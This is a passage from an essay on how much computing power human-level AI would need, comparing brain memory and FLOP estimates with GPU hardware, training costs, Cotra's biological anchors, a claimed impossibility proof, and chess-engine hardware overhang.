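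Spread over 100 trillion synapses, 10 gigabytes is about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes explains this seemingly absurd figure by pointing out that synapses do calculations as well as store information, so a fact used in a thousand different calculations may need a thousand synapses. For example, an artificial network can use one set of parameters to find edges anywhere in a picture, while each small patch of visual cortex presumably has to learn about edges for itself. Byrnes admits that he has no comparably neat explanation for most other brain regions.

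Byrnes later raised the limit tenfold because of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Those books might take up 3 gigabytes as compressed text. But Peek also memorised telephone directories, which are much harder to compress, and Byrnes decided in 2024 that he could comfortably defend only 100 gigabytes. He also conceded that he had confused the space needed to store what a brain knows with the space it needs for learning. A brain might loosely track an enormous number of hypotheses, nearly all of them false, in case evidence begins to support one. Engineers can delete this information once a model has finished training, but a mind that keeps learning has to retain it. Byrnes guesses that it is needed less than 1% of the time, in which case a machine could keep it in slower storage.

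This depends heavily on Byrnes's guess about how much people know compared with GPT-3. One commenter objected that he was close to assuming his conclusion, because he took for granted that a 2022 language model already stored everything that human-level language requires. Byrnes answers that people are better than such models at working out things they don't yet know how to do, and he doesn't think this comes from storing more information.

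*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second. A fast typist, for example, produces about ten characters a second, and each character of English carries about one bit, because readers can usually guess what comes next. At that rate, a person's behaviour over 25 years without sleep would carry about 1 gigabyte.

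This supports a small memory only if people store knowledge about as slowly as they act, and they may store it faster. Zheng and Meister themselves estimate that the senses deliver about a billion bits a second, and someone may remember many faces and places without doing anything that reveals it. The figure also doesn't limit how much computation goes into each bit. GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion parameters to produce each token (a word or a piece of one), which carries only a few bits.

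The consequences for hardware are easy to work out.

| If a brain stores | Gaming cards to hold it | H100s to hold it | Time to fetch it all once at 1,000 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GB | 1 | 1 | 0.01 seconds |
| 100 GB | 5 | 2 | 0.1 seconds |
| 100 TB | about 4,200 | 1,250 | 100 seconds |

If everything a person knows takes up 10 gigabytes, one gaming card can hold it all and read through it 100 times a second. If it takes up 100 gigabytes, the card has enough bandwidth to read it all ten times a second, but not enough memory to hold it. Five cards could hold it, each reading its own 20 gigabytes 50 times a second. A single card would have to fetch 76 of the 100 gigabytes from the PC's main memory at about 30 gigabytes a second, so a full pass would take about two and a half seconds.

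Byrnes doubts that a mind needs to go through everything it knows at each step. Suppose a friend shows you a painting and asks whether it reminds you of anything. It doesn't, until she mentions a drawing she once made of you at school, and then you see the likeness. If the brain compared everything it sees with everything it knows, you wouldn't have needed the hint. So most of what people know is probably unused at any moment, and a program might be able to keep most of its knowledge in slower memory.

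### A hundred cards for bandwidth

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and hardware, disagreed with *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, both when he read a draft and later in the comments. His main objection is that the more compactly information is stored, the more computation it takes to use. A small neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in very little space, but it has to use all its parameters to compute what is at a single point. A large table of the same scene takes up much more space but gives the answer in a few steps. Cannell thinks the brain is more like the table. If so, compressing its contents into 100 gigabytes will greatly increase the arithmetic needed to use them.

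He then looks at what it would take to run the brain's circuit as it is. Suppose spikes arrive at synapses 10¹⁴ times a second, and that the chip has to fetch one byte each time, the weight of that synapse. The card fetches 10¹² bytes a second, so

10¹⁴ bytes a second ÷ 10¹² bytes a second per card = 100 cards.

The result is only as reliable as the assumed firing rate. At 0.1 spikes a second, the rate Byrnes prefers, ten cards would be enough. But this estimate covers only bandwidth, not memory capacity. A hundred cards hold 2.4 terabytes in total, and storing a separate byte for every synapse would take about 4,200 cards.

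Cannell also doubts that the card's rated speed applies. The card reaches that speed by multiplying full grids of numbers, but most of the possible connections between neighbouring neurons in the cortex don't exist. Treating the missing connections as zeros gives a grid of at least 10¹⁵ entries, and going through it 100 times a second takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 1,200 cards at the speed in the table above. In the same discussion, a computer engineer who works on chips for running AI models estimated that 17 H100s could do the arithmetic. He thought the memory would take about 960 data-centre chips and that the whole machine might cost $50 million.

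Byrnes replies that a program doesn't have to copy the circuit. Neurons in the cortex form columns of about a hundred, and he suspects that a programmer who understood what a column does could write it as one unit. The engineer estimated 68 terabytes for the weights, but programs that recognise speech, label images or control motors use only between a hundredth and a hundred-thousandth of that.

He adds that if the brain uses so much space in order to save arithmetic, it should get more thinking out of each FLOP than GPT-3 does, but by his rough estimate it gets less. Cannell redid the calculation and found the two about equal, so the comparison is weak evidence.

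Cannell's arithmetic looks right for any program that copies the brain synapse by synapse. Byrnes's estimate depends on a different kind of program, which nobody has written. Today's language models provide limited evidence for his estimate, because they are large and still fall short of people in some ways. Glenn Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, thinks OpenAI probably designed its mainstream model GPT-4o to run one copy on a server of eight H100s, the ideal target at the time. Such a server has 640 gigabytes of memory, over six times what Byrnes allows for a whole brain. Byrnes would answer that these models know far more facts than any person. They do, but we still don't know how small a model could be if it knew only what one person knows.

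Because of the memory dispute, it is unclear whether one gaming card could run a program that matches people, but the dispute has little bearing on the claim about the largest clusters. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, by an online commentator, lists 14 terabytes of fast memory for a rack of 72 GB200s and 20 for a rack of the later GB300s. At one byte per synapse, eight of the older racks or five of the newer ones would have enough memory for a brain. The clusters also have enough bandwidth, since a single GB200 rack fetches nearly 6 × 10¹⁴ bytes a second, about six times what Cannell requires.

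A program that runs on many chips also has to pass data between them, but a brain's spikes would produce little traffic. Each message only needs to identify the neuron that fired, and five bytes are enough to number all 100 billion neurons. At 0.1 to 1 spikes a second per neuron, the whole brain would produce 50 to 500 gigabytes of messages a second. The links inside one GB200 rack can carry about 130,000 gigabytes a second.

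### Are chips still getting better?

Dettmers also bases his argument on the difficulty of moving data. A processor keeps the data it will need soonest in small stores called caches, beside the circuits that do the arithmetic. Larger caches use the same technology but are slower because the data has farther to travel, and he says the resources needed to move it grow with the square of the distance. As transistors shrink, the efficiency of arithmetic improves faster than that of data movement, so memory now fills almost the whole chip. He says a manufacturer could easily build a chip that does 10¹⁹ operations a second, but nobody could supply it with data fast enough to make it useful.

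This supports Cannell's claim about the single gaming card. A cluster could still be enough, because its bandwidth grows with the number of chips, and the figures above leave plenty to spare even at one byte per synapse.

Dettmers also argues that graphics processors stopped improving in performance per cost around 2018, and that manufacturers have since relied on one-time gains: special circuits for multiplying grids of numbers, faster memory, and less precise numbers, from 16 bits down to 8 and then 4. He thinks each equal improvement in a model takes several times the resources of the one before. While chips improved exponentially, AI companies could make steady progress with steadily rising costs. Without that improvement, he expects costs to rise exponentially, and in December 2025 he predicted that scaling would last one or perhaps two more years.

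The date of 2018 doesn't fit the prices well. The V100, which Nvidia launched in 2017, already had 16-bit arithmetic, circuits for multiplying grids of numbers, and fast stacked memory. The H100 does eight to ten times as much arithmetic at the same precision and has typically sold for around $30,000, compared with $10,000 for the V100. Performance per dollar therefore roughly tripled in five years, without counting the later moves to 8 and 4 bits. Dettmers has a point about the trend, though "no longer improve" is too strong. Progress has slowed sharply since the late 1990s, when Moravec saw computers doubling in performance every year, a pace that would have produced a 32-fold gain over five years.

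Clusters have also kept growing, from a record of 300,000 H100 equivalents in June 2025 to well over a million in 2026. This doesn't refute him, because he complains that progress now requires buying ever more chips, and the two years he allowed haven't passed.

Dan Fu, a vice-president at Together AI, replied within a week. According to the company's summary, *Research POV* (2025), he points out that leading training runs use only about 20% of their chips' capacity, and that running a finished model often uses less than 10%. He also argues that existing models are weak evidence of what existing hardware can do, because companies trained them on older chips and smaller clusters. Together AI makes money by getting more out of chips, so it has a financial interest in the answer.

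Perfect use of the chips would make training five times faster, but no real program gets that far. Less precise numbers could speed it up further. Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that converting DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese language model, from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers lowered its score from 85 to 84 on one broad test of knowledge and raised it from 89 to 91 on a mathematics competition. Halving the bits also halves the memory a model takes up and the data a chip has to fetch, so a 24-gigabyte card can hold about 48 billion parameters at 4 bits. However, Nvidia sells the chips, and its test covers running a model, which is easier to do at low precision than training one. If 4-bit numbers doubled the speed of training and the chips never sat idle, the total gain would be tenfold, the order of magnitude that Fu hopes for, but this is more of an upper limit than a forecast.

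The low figure for running models also supports Dettmers more than it first appears to. Suppose a gaming card runs a model for one user, with one byte per parameter. The card does one multiplication and one addition with each parameter it fetches, but it could do about 80 operations in the time each fetch takes. It therefore uses about 2.5% of its capacity, however well it is programmed.

Companies get around this by serving many users at once, so that the chip can use each parameter it fetches for all of them. Dettmers himself says that large models are cheap to run only for a company with many customers. This approach would help anyone who wanted a thousand identical artificial workers, but not someone running one mind on one gaming PC. It would help less if the thousand workers each learned different things, because their parameters would diverge.

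By 2026 the newer hardware Fu was waiting for had arrived. The Decoder reported that Nvidia's B300, a successor to the H100, brought in most of the company's AI revenue, and that the H100's share had fallen below 10%. The two men mostly disagree about whether existing machines could train a program that matches people, and whether today's methods could produce one with more hardware.

### Electricity

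Colossus 1 draws about 300 megawatts for some 230,000 chips, according to OODA Loop. That is an average of 1.3 kilowatts per chip, or 65 times the brain's 20 watts.

Byrnes thinks that computers' higher power use hardly matters. In his example, a machine that uses 1,000 times as much power as a brain draws 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even with cooling, the total is well below the minimum wage where he lives. Chips cost more than power and cooling. When he wrote in 2023, eight linked data-centre processors rented for just under $10 an hour, and he thought that a machine as capable as John von Neumann would transform the world at that price.

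Electricity is a bigger expense under the high estimates. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a program would need 100 H100s, which would draw 130 kilowatts at Colossus 1's rate per chip and cost $13 an hour to power. Many people earn less than $13 an hour, so although the program could still run, using it in their place would make little economic sense.

Energy also limits how many copies can run. The 99 data centres that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for their computers, not counting cooling. That would power about 12 million copies if each used 1.3 kilowatts, or about 120,000 if each used 130 kilowatts.

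Dettmers thinks energy sets a firmer limit. He argues that human intelligence has reached a physical boundary, because a pregnant woman has to feed two brains and her gut couldn't absorb enough food if brains were bigger. He believes digital computers are close to similar limits. But a data centre can draw far more energy than a body can get from food. New Carlisle's computers alone can draw more power than the city of San Diego uses on average. The comparison with an animal fits better for a robot that has to carry its computer and battery.

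## If a computer could run the right program, could we find that program?

Colossus 2 could run more than a million programs at once if each needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's estimate for a human brain. But someone must first find the right program, and today people get their most capable programs by training them.

### Training costs more than running

Training ResNet-152, the photo-labelling program, took about a billion times the 10¹⁰ FLOP that it needs for one picture. Most of the difference is repetition. ImageNet, the usual collection of training photos for such programs, has about 1.3 million of them, and engineers typically go through the whole set around 100 times. For every picture, the computer runs the network and then works backwards through its layers to find out how each parameter should change, which can take twice as much arithmetic as the run itself. So

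1.3 million pictures × 100 passes × 3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

within a factor of three of the published estimate, 10¹⁹. Programs that learn by trial and error repeat themselves too. Carlsmith gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which played 4.9 million games against itself. A larger version played 29 million.

As language models grow, the cost of training them rises faster than the cost of running them. The computer scientist Boaz Barak explains why in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022). The cost of running a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters. But a larger model is only worth having if it also trains on more text, and DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the amount of text should double whenever the number of parameters does. A model 100 times as large therefore costs about 100 times as much to run and 10,000 times as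 much to train. Starting from $5 million for GPT-3, Barak estimated that training would cost $50 billion for a model with 10 trillion parameters and $5 trillion for one with 100 trillion, at the prices of the time.

A model with one parameter for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would be an extreme case. The Chinchilla rule works out at about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and each token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter to process and 6 to train on. If the model handles ten tokens a second, then

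running: 10¹⁴ × 2 × 10 = 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

training: 10¹⁴ × 6 × (20 × 10¹⁴) = 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Two H100s could do the arithmetic for running it, though holding it in memory would take over a thousand. Colossus 2 would need about 27 years to train it, even at full rated speed. Barak points out that there is no reason to expect an artificial network to get the same ability out of each parameter as a brain gets out of each synapse, so these figures aren't a forecast. But they show that a machine could be more than fast enough to run a program and still be far too slow to train it.

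### A lifetime of computation

People have to learn as well, and their learning can be expressed in the same units. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, then over its first 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, it performs

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

This total includes everything the brain does in that time, even during sleep. AI companies passed it years ago. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and that xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶.

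| Computation | FLOP | Lifetimes | Time on Colossus 2 at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brain's first 30 years | 10²⁴ | 1 | 12 minutes |
| Training GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 | 4 hours |
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 | 4 days |

Neither model could do everything that a 30-year-old can, so something has to account for the difference.

Perhaps the estimate for the brain is too low. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, a lifetime of brain computation comes to 10²⁶ FLOP. That is five times GPT-4's training compute but only a fifth of Grok 4's. To match Grok 4, a brain would have to perform 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 500 times Carlsmith's central figure. The highest estimates are well above that. The one based on the network that Beniaguev's group trained puts a lifetime at 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, 4,000 times Grok 4's training compute. This explanation is therefore possible, but it requires the brain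 to be much more powerful than most of the evidence suggests.

Today's training methods may also get less out of each operation than a brain does. They have certainly been inefficient, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same result with less computation. But comparing them with a brain slightly understates their efficiency, because much of a language model's training is spent learning things that no single person knows.

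A newborn brain may also have a head start. Evolution shaped nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years, and the lifetime total excludes that.

### How much could evolution have passed on?

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes describes a school of thought that regards the brain as something like a learning program trained on millions of lifetimes of experience. If that is right, training an AI on one lifetime's worth of computation would not be enough.

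Evolution had to pass on whatever it learned mostly through the genome, which is small. The genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four chemicals and so carries two bits, which makes 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. That is one bit for every 16,000 synapses in the brain, so evolution can't have set the brain's connections one by one, the way training sets a model's parameters. Even Byrnes's low estimate of what an adult brain stores, 10 gigabytes, is 13 times the size of the genome. The genome also has to encode the rest of the body, and much of it seems to do nothing.

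So most of what an adult knows must come from experience, but the genome does have room for a good learner. *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor*, a 2021 post by Byrnes, links to his comparison of the genome to a program's source code, which is different from a set of trained parameters. The code that trains a large language model is also tiny compared with the model it produces.

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* suggests more specifically what such source code might contain. A cost function is a formula that scores a learner's mistakes, and training changes the parameters to improve the score. Language models mostly learn from one cost function, which scores how well they predict the next token. The essay's author has proposed since 2016 that evolution gave the brain many highly specific cost functions, which train different parts of the cortex to learn what the animal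 needs. The essay also describes Byrnes's version, in which one subsystem of the brain learns during life and another steers it. If this hypothesis is right, a small genome could have a large effect, since a rule such as "pay attention to faces" takes up much less space than everything a child then learns from faces.

Byrnes accepts that the brain has some inherited fine-tuning, for instance in how its parts connect and how fast they learn. He suspects that a few programmers could find suitable settings by trial and error.

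I think the size of the genome supports him only halfway, because a short answer can take a very long search.

The genome's size limits how much information evolution passed on, but we can't infer from it how much computation went into finding that information. Similarly, a six-digit code is short, but a thief may have to try a million combinations to find it.

### Cotra's anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, tried to quantify both the lifetime and the search. Her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It then estimates when somebody could afford to train it. Cotra used several comparisons with biology and gave each a weight, because she didn't trust any single one.

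Her lifetime anchor starts from the 10²⁴ FLOP worked out above, which she thought would cost about $10 million in 2019. According to *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor*, she then multiplied this by a factor centred on 1,000, because she expected computers to learn less efficiently than brains. That brings the anchor to about 10²⁷ FLOP, only twice the compute used to train Grok 4. She gave it just 5% of the weight because it didn't fit researchers' measurements of the training neural networks need, and because it implied that people could have trained transformative AI years earlier.

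The evolution anchor is at the other extreme. Cotra pictured nearly all the animals that have ever had neurons as tiny worms, with about 10²¹ alive at any time and each performing about 10⁴ FLOP/s. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, a few hundred million years, this gives

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Repeating evolution's search would take all the AI chips in the world in January 2026, running at full speed, about 200 billion years, so existing machines could not find the program this way.

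But engineers wouldn't have to search as evolution did. If 10⁴¹ FLOP produced the 6.2 billion bits of the human genome, each bit took more than 10³¹ FLOP, or about 30,000 times the computation used to train Grok 4. Most of that computation took place in the nervous systems of worms, and natural selection favored offspring rather than intelligence. However, 10⁴¹ FLOP isn't a safe upper limit, because it covers only the computation inside nervous systems. A computer that replayed evolution would also have to simulate the world those animals lived in.

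Cotra gave most weight to estimates between the two, based on how much training a neural network would need if running it took about as much computation as a brain. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050. In 2022 she moved it forward to about 2040.

Cotra justified the factor of 1,000 partly by noting that human inventions tend to be less efficient than their biological counterparts. Byrnes objected that this counts the inefficiency twice, since Carlsmith's estimate already converts neurons and synapses into the operations of a computer. By his estimate in 2021, simulating a brain would take about 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times what a real brain uses. It would be a mistake to multiply that by another 1,000, to 200 megawatts, because machines are generally inefficient. This is a good objection when it comes to running the program, but a weaker one against Cotra's other reason for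 the factor, that neural networks need so much data. A learner that needs 1,000 times as much experience has to perform 1,000 times as many operations.

Byrnes answers that by supposing that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm that is quite unlike today's neural networks, that people could understand, and that nobody has discovered yet. If so, it is no surprise that nobody trained transformative AI years ago, and training it might cost less than $10 million once somebody finds the algorithm. Byrnes gives this more than a 25% chance if the assumptions hold, though he says he doesn't exactly believe them. Cotra had more or less ruled out those assumptions in her report.

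Yudkowsky doubts that biology is any guide to how much computation AI will need, and his *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* mainly criticizes Cotra's report. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were useful for setting limits on when AI might arrive, not for predicting the year. These limits are very loose, because the evolution anchor is 10¹⁷ times the basic figure for a lifetime.

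### Twenty, or several hundred million

Karnofsky and Byrnes also disagree about how much more computation training takes than a year of work. By the time a person is a competent engineer at 20, her brain has done about 20 times as much computation as it does in a year on the job. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes Karnofsky's suggestion that the ratio for AI might be "several hundred million". Byrnes believes Karnofsky extrapolated this figure from language models.

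The two figures lead to opposite answers about existing hardware. A year at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is about 3 × 10²² FLOP. Multiplying that by 20 gives 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which Colossus 2 could do in under ten minutes. Multiplying it by 300 million gives about 10³¹ FLOP, which would take Colossus 2 around two centuries.

Language models have not shown a factor of several hundred million. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and uses about 10²⁰ FLOP to produce ten tokens a second for a year, so its factor is about 3,000. Under the Chinchilla rule, the factor is proportional to model size, and it would be about 20 million for the model with 100 trillion parameters. Karnofsky's figure is therefore plausible for a huge model that learns the way today's models do.

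Byrnes has no settled explanation for why people need so much less data. One possible explanation, which he attributes to Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about advanced AI, is that the brain is big enough to benefit from millions of years of learning, but our ancestors didn't live nearly that long. By the Chinchilla rule, a brain with 100 trillion synapses would need 20 tokens for each synapse, which would take about 6 million years at ten tokens a second.

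Byrnes sees some truth in this, but he doubts that the brain's memory is anywhere near big enough. If it holds 100 gigabytes, and each byte counts as one parameter, the rule gives about 6,000 years. That is a lot less, but still 300 times as long as it takes to raise an engineer, so a smaller memory leaves much of the puzzle unsolved. He also points out that people's skills tend to level off with practice, which is odd if people are thousands of years short of the ideal amount. The rule also describes one kind of neural network, which the cortex may not resemble at all.

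If the factor is 20 and a gaming PC can run a human-level AI, as Byrnes thinks likely, people could also train one from scratch on hardware that no government could trace. One card working at human speed would need 20 years. A hundred cards would need about ten weeks, but only if copies of the program could learn different things at the same time and pool the results.

It is unclear whether copies of a program that learn different things could be merged into a single program that has learned them all. In the discussion under *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor*, Byrnes imagines ten copies of a program that has reached the level of an eight-year-old, each spending an hour on a different activity, such as reading about trucks or watching a baking show. Engineers routinely do something similar to merging with today's neural networks when they average the changes computed from many examples.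 One commenter mentions an image network that needed 117,000 small training steps in the usual way but only 3,000 when each step used all the data, so with unlimited hardware the training could finish 39 times sooner. The commenter adds that brains are not evidence against merging, because animals cannot split and recombine themselves.

Byrnes agrees that learning in parallel would help, but he doesn't know whether it would cut 30 years to 15 or to 2. Some things have to be learned in order, such as multiplication before advanced algebra, however many copies are studying.

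### A claimed proof of impossibility

All these estimates assume that training can find the program if it goes on long enough. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) grants that human thought is a kind of computation, so the right program exists. But it claims to prove that learning this program from examples of human behaviour is intractable, meaning that it can't be done in any practical amount of time.

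Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, and intractable if the time grows faster than that. For example, if each extra bit of input doubles the work, an input of 300 bits takes about 10⁹⁰ steps, which is more than any conceivable hardware could perform.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes. Each pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, and both are strings of ones and zeros. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no longer than her computer's memory allows, such that

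Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation, Bₛ is the set of things people might do in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, a program that picks at random succeeds 1% of the time. Dr. Ingenia only has to find a program that beats this rate by a small margin, ε, and she doesn't have to succeed on every attempt. The margin may shrink as n, the length of the situation's description, increases, but not too fast. The argument is that if the task is intractable under these generous conditions, it must be at least as hard for real engineers.

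The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, which has nothing to do with people. Someone provides a source of examples, each with an input and a yes-or-no answer, and promises that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to tell which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is intractable, given the usual assumptions of the field. The rest of the argument goes like this:

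1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast method that solves her learning problem.
2. Give it the examples from the puzzle in place of human behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on new examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If that program does noticeably better than chance, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, then almost certainly none does.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara showed to be impossible. So Dr. Ingenia can't have such a method.

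Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They conclude the same about whole capacities such as language and perception, and call existing systems "decoys" that look human only until someone tests them rigorously.

The problem is in step 2. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that a method for learning human behaviour may work on human behaviour and fail on the puzzle's examples. The proof works only if the method has to work on every source of examples that a computer could generate quickly, including sources that nobody could learn, such as the output of a cryptographic function designed to look random. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For instance, a chess player's moves follow the rules of chess,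 and the things people see have the regularities of natural images. The theorem shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would rule out things that already work, because the mathematics doesn't depend on the examples coming from people. Applied to the correct labels for ImageNet photos instead of human behaviour, the proof would imply that learning to label the photos is intractable, but programs have done this well since 2012. It would even imply that learning to tell whether a picture is brighter than average grey is intractable. Particular cases like these can be easy even when the general problem is hard.

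That objection looks decisive. It also answers the argument that Dr. Ingenia's conditions are easier than real life. They are easier in most respects, but unlike a real engineer, she has to cope with any possible source of examples. Language models are also a problem for the broader conclusion, since they predict the next word that a person wrote far more often than chance. Their success doesn't refute the theorem, which is about how difficulty grows as situations become longer, and text is only part of what people do. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that existing systems fail even Dr. Ingenia's low standard.

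To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour with mathematical precision and then show that this behaviour in particular is hard to learn. One could argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results nobody could predict from examples. Guerzhoy doubts this argument because people have little working memory and do long calculations on paper, and a learner that could see what they wrote down would have a much easier task. A repaired proof would also have to account for the assumptions that engineers build into their programs to make learning easier, such as using one set of parameters across a whole picture. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable, and doesn't claim to have shown that it is learnable.

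Many other arguments against language models depend on the same question about learning. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts the best-known ones by what would be impossible if they were right. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, argues that intelligence needs an internal model of how the world works and that language models lack one. Mathematicians have shown that large enough neural networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, so such a model could probably exist inside one. But it is unclear whether training on text would ever produce it.

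Guerzhoy also argues from evolution that if producing beings with human language is intractable for any physical process, it is very strange that the Earth produced some. Either the usual assumptions about hard problems are wrong, or something exponentially unlikely happened here. The second explanation can't be dismissed entirely, because even if it happened on only one planet in the universe, anyone wondering about it would live on that planet. This possibility also affects Cotra's evolution anchor, because a search that succeeded by extraordinary luck after 10⁴¹ FLOP could take far longer the next time.

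## Has progress come from faster machines or from better programs?

In chess, home computers were fast enough to match the best human players years before anyone wrote a program good enough to do it on them. Beating Garry Kasparov in 1997 took the supercomputer Deep Blue. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, found that a modern program would have played at Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1994.

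### Chess on a 1994 home computer

Hippke estimated how well a chess program would play on older computers without running it on them. A chess program examines positions that could arise later in the game, and on a slower processor it examines fewer of them in the same time. Hippke therefore set different limits on how many positions Stockfish 8, one of the strongest programs of its kind, could examine in a game. He ran about 10,000 games between these limited versions, with some older programs for calibration, and gave each version an Elo rating. (Elo is the scale used to rank chess players. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% of the points.) He used old speed tests to work out which processors could have examined that many positions in the time a tournament game allows.

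On 2019 hardware, the chess program Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3400. Its rating fell to 2850, Kasparov's level, at 68 MIPS, slightly less than the 70 MIPS of Intel's 486-DX4-100 from 1994. Hippke thinks his figures for computing power are off by perhaps 20% and certainly by less than 50%, which hardly matters when the differences are factors of hundreds.

By Moravec's figure, Deep Blue had about 44,000 times the computing power that Stockfish needed. Hippke estimates a smaller overhang, a factor of 100 to 1,000 or just over ten years of hardware progress, because he compares Stockfish with the best PC programs of each period.

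Much of the reduction in computation comes from rejecting bad moves sooner. A program that considers six moves in every position and looks ten turns ahead has to examine 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, positions. If it can safely dismiss three of the six moves each time, it examines only 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

In the discussion of his post, Hippke says that he gave the simulated machine a gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of on a 486. According to his follow-up, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), this makes a difference of only a few rating points. But the method may have made the old machine look weaker than it was, because matches between versions of the same program exaggerate the rating gap between them. In the Stockfish team's own tests, the 2013 version was 631 points behind the 2021 version, but in a list that compares many programs the gap was only 379.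 If Hippke's tests similarly exaggerated how much Stockfish loses on slow hardware, its rating on a real 486 would have been above 2850.

Neural networks, which now power most AI, adapt less well to old machines. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, which is built around a neural network, needs about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on a slow processor. That difference is small compared with a factor of 100 to 1,000, but he expects some old machines to be unable to run such a network at all. One commenter replied that these machines could still run the network slowly by loading it one layer at a time.

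Programmers in 1994 probably also could not have developed Stockfish. Its developers test each new version against old ones, and small improvements show up only over many games. At five hours a game, 10,000 tournament games would have taken a single 486 nearly six years.

A better program can help a slow machine only up to a point. Stockfish's advantage shrinks on the 386 PCs that preceded the 486, because a computer that examines very few positions plays badly whatever program it runs. Hippke guesses that the gain on old hardware will stay below a factor of 1,000.

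In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) offered a prize of $1,000 to $10,000 for the opposite experiment, running an old program on new hardware. In his follow-up, Hippke found that the Stockfish of 2013 needs 32 times as much computation as the Stockfish of 2021 to play equally well, but good home processors became only about 8 times faster in those years. An eightfold speed-up gave the old program 189 extra points, which is 50% of the total improvement if that is 379 points and 30% if it is 631. Better programs therefore account for the other 50 to 70%. Hippke tested only fast games of 30 seconds or less, though he expects the result to hold for longer ones.

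### Small programs that match large ones

More recent evidence comes from ARC, a set of puzzles that are easy for people but have been hard for machines. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, trained a network with only 7 million parameters to solve these puzzles. It solved 44.6% of the public test puzzles in the first version of ARC and 7.8% in the harder second version. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, solved 15.8% and 1.3%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 37.0% and 4.9%. However, xAI's Grok 4 did better than the small network on both versions.

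The network, called the Tiny Recursive Model, starts with a guess at the answer and a set of numerical working notes. It updates the notes six times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats the cycle. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that larger versions did worse on hard Sudoku puzzles. She thinks this is because they had only 1,000 training examples and fit them too closely. Training on ARC took about three days on four H100s. Even if the chips had run at their full rated speed, they would have performed only about 10²¹ FLOP, about 1/300 of what was used to train GPT-3.

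At two bytes per parameter, the network takes up 14 megabytes, so it would fit in the memory of the 286 that Yudkowsky had in mind. But the network also needs learned labels, which the figure of 7 million parameters leaves out. It trains on 1,000 variants of each puzzle, and each variant has its own label, a list of 512 numbers. For the 960 puzzles used with the first version of ARC, the labels come to about 490 million numbers, 70 times the network's parameter count.

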